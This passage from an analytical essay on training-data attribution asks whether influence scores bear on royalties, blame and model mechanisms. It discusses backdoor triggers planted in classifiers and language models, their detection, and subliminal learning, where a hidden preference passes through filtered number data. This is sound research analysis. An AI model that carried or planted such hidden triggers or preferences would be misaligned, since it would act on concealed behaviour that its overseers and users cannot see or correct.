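Wang and colleagues argue that their scores are relevant to royalties. They took a Wikipedia passage about a musician from GPT-2's training data, had GPT-4 write texts that resembled it to varying degrees, and ranked about 320,000 training passages by their contribution to the model's loss on each text. The table shows the original passage's average rank under their method and, for reference, under a method that only compares words.

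| Text | In-Run Data Shapley (second order) | Influence function | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| New story on a similar topic | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

They conclude that some owners of training data should receive a share of royalties even when an output doesn't resemble their work. The ranks do show that the scores detect more than shared wording. But they don't measure how much each passage contributed, and one ranked 142nd might have contributed very little. GPT-4 wrote the test texts, so the scores measure how training helped GPT-2 predict them, not why GPT-2 produced anything. We don't know whether GPT-2 would have predicted the story any worse without the passage, since other texts about musicians might have taken its place. Scores also can't settle whether a contribution deserves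 payment, because that is a question about fairness.

Blame raises similar problems at a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues ask which stage of a model's development, such as pretraining or a later round of fine-tuning, is accountable for a behaviour. They define a stage's effect as the difference between the actual model and one that skips that stage's updates but goes through all the later stages, which is a single-case claim of the right form. To avoid retraining, though, they estimate the effect of each update separately and add the estimates. Suppose two rounds of fine-tuning both teach a model the same harmful shortcut, and either would have been enough. Each round's effect is then 0, so the effects sum to 0, even though skipping both rounds would have prevented the harm. Even an accurate estimate would establish only a cause, and in Chockler and Halpern's work, blame also depends on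 what the agent could have expected to happen.

The natural unit for a claim of copying is the work rather than the individual file. If ten websites carry the same article and a model recites it, each copy may have a leave-one-out effect of 0. Those scores would be weak evidence against copying, because removing all ten copies might have prevented the recitation. A high score doesn't establish copying either, because a document can affect an answer when the model learns only a fact or a common phrase from it.

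Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, cite copyright among the reasons for tracing a generated picture to its training images. They note that most methods estimate how removing an image would change a training loss, which needn't reflect any change in what the model generates. Diffusion models make pictures by removing noise in stages, so they instead add noise to the finished picture and estimate how differently the original model and one trained without a particular training image would remove it. This is closer to what an artist would want to know. But their fast version drops or rescales several terms that matter little for ranking, so its scores are better suited to finding candidate images than to measuring how much each one contributed.

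An engineer could then remove every copy of the top candidate, retrain with the same seed and request the same picture again. If the picture changed, that would be evidence that the original depended on the removed image, but not that the model had copied it. If the image was a photograph of a lighthouse, for example, the model might only have learned from it what lighthouses look like.

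## Whether influential data reveal how the model computes an output

Suppose an engineer removes a lighthouse photograph from the training data, retrains the model with the same seed, and gets a different picture. The engineer then knows that the original picture depended on the photograph, but still doesn't know how the network produces a picture when someone asks for a lighthouse.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished etiological explanations, which give the causes that led to something, from constitutive ones, which describe the causal workings that make it up. An etiological explanation of a patient's leaking heart valve might be that she had rheumatic fever as a child. A constitutive explanation is that the valve's flaps don't close, so blood flows backwards at every beat. Both are correct, but someone who knew only about the fever couldn't describe how the blood was flowing.

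Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave constitutive explanation its best-known form in 2000. In their account, a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce some change. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that mechanistic interpretability is mechanistic in this sense. Craver later proposed testing whether something is a working part of a mechanism by checking whether changing the part changes what the whole does, and whether setting the whole to work changes the part. A heart valve meets both conditions, but a training document meets neither, because deleting the file after training doesn't change the model's answers and questioning the model doesn't change the file.

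Training is not another level of the mechanism in the sense that Williams and colleagues use. They stress that mechanisms have many levels and that there is no single correct way to divide up a network, but the things at their lower levels are parts of the things at higher levels, as ion channels are parts of a neuron. Training ends before the model answers, so it is not part of the mechanism that produces the answer.

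Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that researchers study trained networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a capacity down into sub-functions, assigning each one to a part of the network, and working out how the parts operate together. One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Highlighting the label as the relevant part of the image doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined the network's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in new cases. Training-data attribution might have ranked photographs containing writing highly. That would be a good clue to where the reliance on text came from, but it wouldn't have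 revealed those neurons.

### Two criteria for a mechanistic method

Barez and colleagues set two criteria for calling an analysis mechanistic. It must target the model's internals, such as intermediate representations, components or learned parameters, and it must establish causes by intervening, for instance by switching a part off (ablation), replacing activations with those from another run (patching), or pushing activations in a chosen direction (steering). They judge that training-data attribution doesn't meet these criteria. They note that many attribution methods use gradients or search the corpus for matching text, and that these methods attribute the behaviour entirely to the data and ignore the computation in between.

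An influence function arguably meets the first criterion, since it differentiates with respect to learned parameters. But it combines the results for all parameters into one number per document, which doesn't show which parameters mattered. The second criterion is harder to meet. An influence function estimates the effect of an intervention, but that intervention changes a document's weight in training, not the parts of the finished model.

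Barez and colleagues still give attribution a supporting role, checking what internal analysis suggests about where a behaviour comes from. The stated goal of influence functions for language models was also to connect data to the components responsible for a behaviour. The survey takes a similar view of probes, which only describe what a model's activations contain but can become part of a mechanistic analysis when someone intervenes on the directions they find. By the same reasoning, an influence score for an attention head contributes to a mechanistic explanation when experiments on the head accompany it.

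The scores from an attribution method can provide evidence about a model's mechanisms even if the method doesn't meet these criteria for being mechanistic.

### Two models with the same scores

Two models can compute an output differently and still have identical influence scores. The following derivation is our own.

Both models take a list of numbers $x$ as input. Model A first computes the intermediate values $h = Ax$ and then returns $\theta^{\top}h$. Model B computes $g = Bx$ and returns $\phi^{\top}g$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are fixed and invertible, and training adjusts only $\theta$ and $\phi$. Let $M = AB^{-1}$, so that $h = Mg$. Then

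$$\theta^{\top}h = (M^{\top}\theta)^{\top}g,$$

which means that model B with $\phi = M^{\top}\theta$ gives the same output as model A for every input. Suppose both models train on the same data without regularisation and the loss has a unique minimum. Training then ends at $\hat\phi = M^{\top}\hat\theta$, and the finished models agree everywhere.

The loss $\ell$ on a training example and the output of interest $f$ depend on the parameters only through what the model returns. By the chain rule,

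$$\nabla_\theta f = M\,\nabla_\phi f, \qquad \nabla_\theta \ell = M\,\nabla_\phi \ell, \qquad H_A = M H_B M^{\top},$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the two Hessians. Substituting these into the influence function, without its constant factor, gives

$$\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H_A^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell = \nabla_\phi f^{\top} M^{\top}(M^{\top})^{-1} H_B^{-1} M^{-1} M\,\nabla_\phi \ell = \nabla_\phi f^{\top} H_B^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi \ell.$$

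Everything that distinguished the two models cancels, so each training example has the same score in both.

For example, suppose model A uses its two input numbers directly, while model B first computes their sum and difference. Both train by least squares on three examples: input (1, 0) with label 4, (0, 1) with label 2, and (1, 1) with label 3. Model A learns weights of 3 and 1 for the two inputs, and model B learns weights of 2 for the sum and 1 for the difference. The table compares them on the input (1, 2).

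| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values | 1 and 2 | 3 and −1 |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Influence scores of the three examples | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1, −1 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 0, 3, −3 | 0, 3, −3 |
| Output with the second intermediate value set to 0 | 3 | 6 |

The two matrices describe different computations, not one model in two notations, because each specifies arithmetic that the system carries out before it applies its weights. As the last row shows, switching off the second intermediate value lowers the output of model A and raises that of model B. Predicting the effect of damage to the system therefore requires knowing which model it is, and this can't be determined from the influence scores or from exact leave-one-out retraining.

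This result doesn't hold for several attribution methods, because they don't use the exact inverse Hessian. Adding 1/3 to the diagonal of the Hessian as damping changes the scores to 0.125, 0.625 and −0.75 in model A, and to about 0.095, 0.762 and −0.857 in model B. A plain product of gradients, the basis of TracIn, gives 1, 2 and −3 in model A and 2, 4 and −6 in model B. Weight decay also makes the scores differ between the models, because it penalises their weights differently. Methods that follow a training run, such as MAGIC, can also give different scores if training stops early, since gradient descent takes a different path in each model.

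However, a score can depend on the mechanism without revealing it. Nobody could work out from the scores 0.125, 0.625 and −0.75 that model A doesn't add its inputs together. Scores can also be computed for a specific internal part, such as an attention head or concept direction, but the analyst has to identify that part first.

The derivation shows that different mechanisms can have identical scores, not that they usually do. Large networks have many minima, and engineers usually stop training early and compute scores with damping, so exact equality would be rare. The same mechanism can also have different scores, as we saw when training on the labels 4, 4 and 4 and on the labels 1, 2 and 9.

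### From influential documents to a way of reasoning

Some researchers have used influence scores to draw conclusions about how a model computes. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated whether models solve simple mathematical problems by retrieving answers they saw in pretraining or by applying a general procedure. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens).

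Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to estimate how much each document influenced the log-probability of the model's whole answer, including its working. To compare questions, they divided each estimate by the answer's information content, which is higher for less probable answers.

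For the factual questions, they found the answer among the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain why they found so few, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the sample contained answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

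The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve the problem. Code or mathematics for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, whereas most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Per unit of information in the answer, individual documents usually influenced reasoning answers less than they influenced factual ones. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models reason by a more general strategy that draws on procedures in many documents, rather than by retrieval.

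They also offer the opposite reading, that the models may rely on documents so rare that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed the important ones. They consider this less likely because the top documents were very relevant, the correlations were strong, and the sample contained many answers that were not influential. It would also be odd for a model to need rare documents to subtract small numbers.

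The missing answers are weaker evidence against retrieval than they seem. With the larger model, the answer was also missing from the top 500 documents for 70 per cent of the factual questions, which Ruis and colleagues chose because they require retrieval. The model answered half of these questions wrongly, and some were obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. Even so, a missing answer isn't by itself a sign that a model used a procedure.

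The correlations could also come from phrasing that the answers share. A model's answer to an arithmetic question consists largely of phrases such as "First, let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses". Documents that teach this style of writing would be influential for every arithmetic question, even if the model retrieved each number separately. Ruis and colleagues tested control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. They judge that formatting accounts for some of the correlation and procedure for most of it. But the answers to these controls presumably contained few such phrases, so the controls may not rule out shared phrasing as the explanation. Scoring only the digits in each answer would be a better test.

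Even if the documents taught the model something general, it may not be the procedure they describe. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) cites work by Nikankin and colleagues as evidence that models rely on surface-level heuristics instead of systematic procedures. Training on a page that derives the formula for a slope could strengthen either a heuristic or a procedure. The scores cover only the feed-forward layers and treat attention as fixed, although some reasoning may take place in attention heads. They also leave out the fine-tuning data, even though fine-tuned models produced the answers.

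Still, the correlations count against one simple mechanism, in which the model looks up every answer in a memorised table. If it did, documents containing the answer should be unusually influential and documents about other numbers should not. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that behaviour can help researchers choose between hypotheses about a mechanism, even if it doesn't reveal what the mechanism is. Both inferences depend on an assumption about what each mechanism would produce. Researchers could test the assumption used here by training small models, some known to retrieve answers and others known to calculate them, and comparing their influence scores.

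Later work has approached the question by choosing the training data in advance. *Procedural Pretraining* reports improvements in several domains when models train on abstract, structured data before language, code or mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) locates useful structures inside models trained this way. This is stronger evidence that procedural data can create reusable internal structures, but it doesn't show that Cohere's models use such structures to calculate slopes. Researchers could test this by looking for activations that represent the difference between two coordinates, replacing them with activations for another difference, and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

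### Inputs that share a mechanism

Influence-type scores may be more informative about which inputs a single model treats alike. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, repeatedly make small changes to a trained model's weights that keep its overall loss low. They then measure whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together:

$$K(z,z') = \mathrm{Cov}_{w}\big[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(z';w)\big].$$

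Here $w$ is a random set of weights near the trained ones. A large covariance means that the two inputs are sensitive to the same changes. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, explain that this covariance is approximately an influence function with a damped Hessian:

$$K(z,z') \approx \nabla\ell(z)^{\top}(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z'),$$

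where $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss and $\gamma$ keeps it close to the trained weights.

Adam and colleagues tested the kernel on a two-layer transformer trained to add and divide whole numbers modulo 97. Across 10,000 inputs, the covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. A plot of the inputs showed one cluster for addition, one for division, and a small third cluster for the trivial case in which the number being divided is zero.

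They also prove that the covariance is exactly zero if the two tasks use separate sets of weights. The experimental results match this prediction, but zero covariance doesn't prove that the weights are separate. In the derivation above, the training example (1, 0) has a score of zero for the input (1, 2), even though in model B both inputs use both intermediate values and both weights. Adam and colleagues also gave addition and division different input vocabularies to encourage separate pathways, so the clusters might partly reflect the vocabularies rather than the arithmetic. Training a model on addition in two vocabularies would show how much separation the vocabulary alone can produce.

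Keenan and colleagues write that this experiment shows that the model relies on distinct circuits, but Adam and colleagues say they don't understand the model well enough to confirm that its mechanisms are separate. They write that their kernel "reveals functional correlation, not causation", and recommend it for finding inputs that deserve closer mechanistic study.

Keenan and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that influence can detect a difference in mechanism, because the difference was planted. A backdoored image classifier might label one picture an aeroplane because it shows one, and another because it contains a checkerboard pattern that an attacker chose as a trigger. To distinguish such cases, Keenan and colleagues measure how strongly the loss for the model's own answer to an input correlates with the model's losses on a small set of trusted examples. Inputs that activate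 the backdoor tend to have lower correlations.

Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method had an average Defense Effectiveness Rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method. In language models, it separated backdoored from normal inputs with an AUROC of at least 0.98, which means it had at least a 98% chance of rating a randomly chosen backdoored input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one.

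The method can detect that a mechanism is unusual without identifying it, and Keenan and colleagues suggest examining the inputs it flags with other interpretability methods. It also requires no training data. The trusted examples serve as a sample of normal processing, so even a perfect detector of this kind wouldn't show that the documents responsible for a behaviour reveal how the model produces it.

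### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Reading the documents that influenced an output can reveal almost nothing about the mechanism that produced it, as in a phenomenon that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, have it continue sequences of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on what remains. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says that it loves cats, even though its fine-tuning data never mention cats.

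Attribution scores don't depend on a document's apparent subject, so they might find the responsible data where a human reader couldn't. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three attribution methods, three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, and three animals per model. They ranked the number sequences, and the individual tokens within them, by their estimated influence on answers naming the animal. They then trained new student models on different parts of the ranking, with ten random seeds each.

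In one model, EK-FAC worked well for a preference for dogs. The top 30 per cent of sequences, or the top 10 per cent of tokens, produced as strong a preference as the full dataset. EK-FAC worked less well for elephants in the same model. When Weckbecker and colleagues ranked whole sequences, results for the largest model were indistinguishable from noise except with dogs. They found no consistent explanation for these differences.

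A rival method was usually better at ranking tokens. Schrodi and colleagues found that teacher models with different favourite animals generate almost identical numbers if they always output the most probable token. Masking the few tokens where their outputs differ, called divergence tokens, largely prevents subliminal learning. For dogs, the 10 per cent of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest contained only 20 per cent of the divergence tokens, yet produced much of the preference. Attribution can therefore sometimes locate the responsible data, but an analyst reading the highest-ranked tokens still sees only digits.

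Nief and colleagues studied how the preference works by intervening inside the student, a Qwen model. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small adjustment to them. They kept the model's standard instructions, which mention its name, during fine-tuning. Turning the adjustment on only at the positions of the word "Qwen" restored most of the preference, while turning it on only at the other positions removed most of it. Within the "Qwen" positions, the effect was concentrated in feed-forward layers in the first half of the network.

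Nief and colleagues also found that the preference usually weakened or disappeared when the instructions in testing differed from those in fine-tuning. With standard instructions in both, a student model fine-tuned at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers. Without instructions in testing, the figure was 12.9 per cent, not far above the original model's 8.9 per cent. A reader could hardly have inferred from a list of influential number sequences that the preference depended on the word "Qwen".

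The effect also depends on how the student is trained. A preference for eagles was strong at LoRA rank 64 and weak at rank 8, and subliminal learning disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. So the same kind of data can produce a preference under one training method but not another. It is less clear whether subliminal learning is always an artefact of LoRA, because the original experiments also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods aren't public.

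### Influence functions as a mechanistic lens

Some researchers describe influence functions as a "mechanistic lens" on harmful outputs. Suppose a model denies that a well-documented massacre took place, and the most influential training documents are articles from state newspapers. If retraining the model without these articles stopped the denial, the articles would be a cause of it, and a developer would have a good reason to filter them out.

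But the articles could have produced the denial through different mechanisms. The model might store the false claim as a fact and use it whenever the subject comes up. It might represent both versions of events and select one based on the language of the question. Or it might imitate the style of a state newspaper whenever a question is phrased in that style. The same articles could rank highest in all three cases, but different new questions would trigger the denial in each. The remedies might also differ, since removing a stored fact wouldn't help if the model were selecting between two versions.

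A ranking can also suggest a source where none exists. Models sometimes invent claims about poorly documented events because their training data contain too little about them. An influence function still ranks some document first, and if that document concerns a similar event, it may look like the source of the invented claim. An analyst might recognize this problem from very low scores, if the scores are accurate enough to compare across questions.

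Calling influence scores a "mechanistic lens" is therefore misleading if it means that they show how the model produces a harmful answer. An analyst can use the scores to help choose which documents to remove and which hypotheses to test inside the model. In the massacre example, the analyst could look for activations that represent the false claim, suppress them, and see whether the denials stop in every language or only in some.
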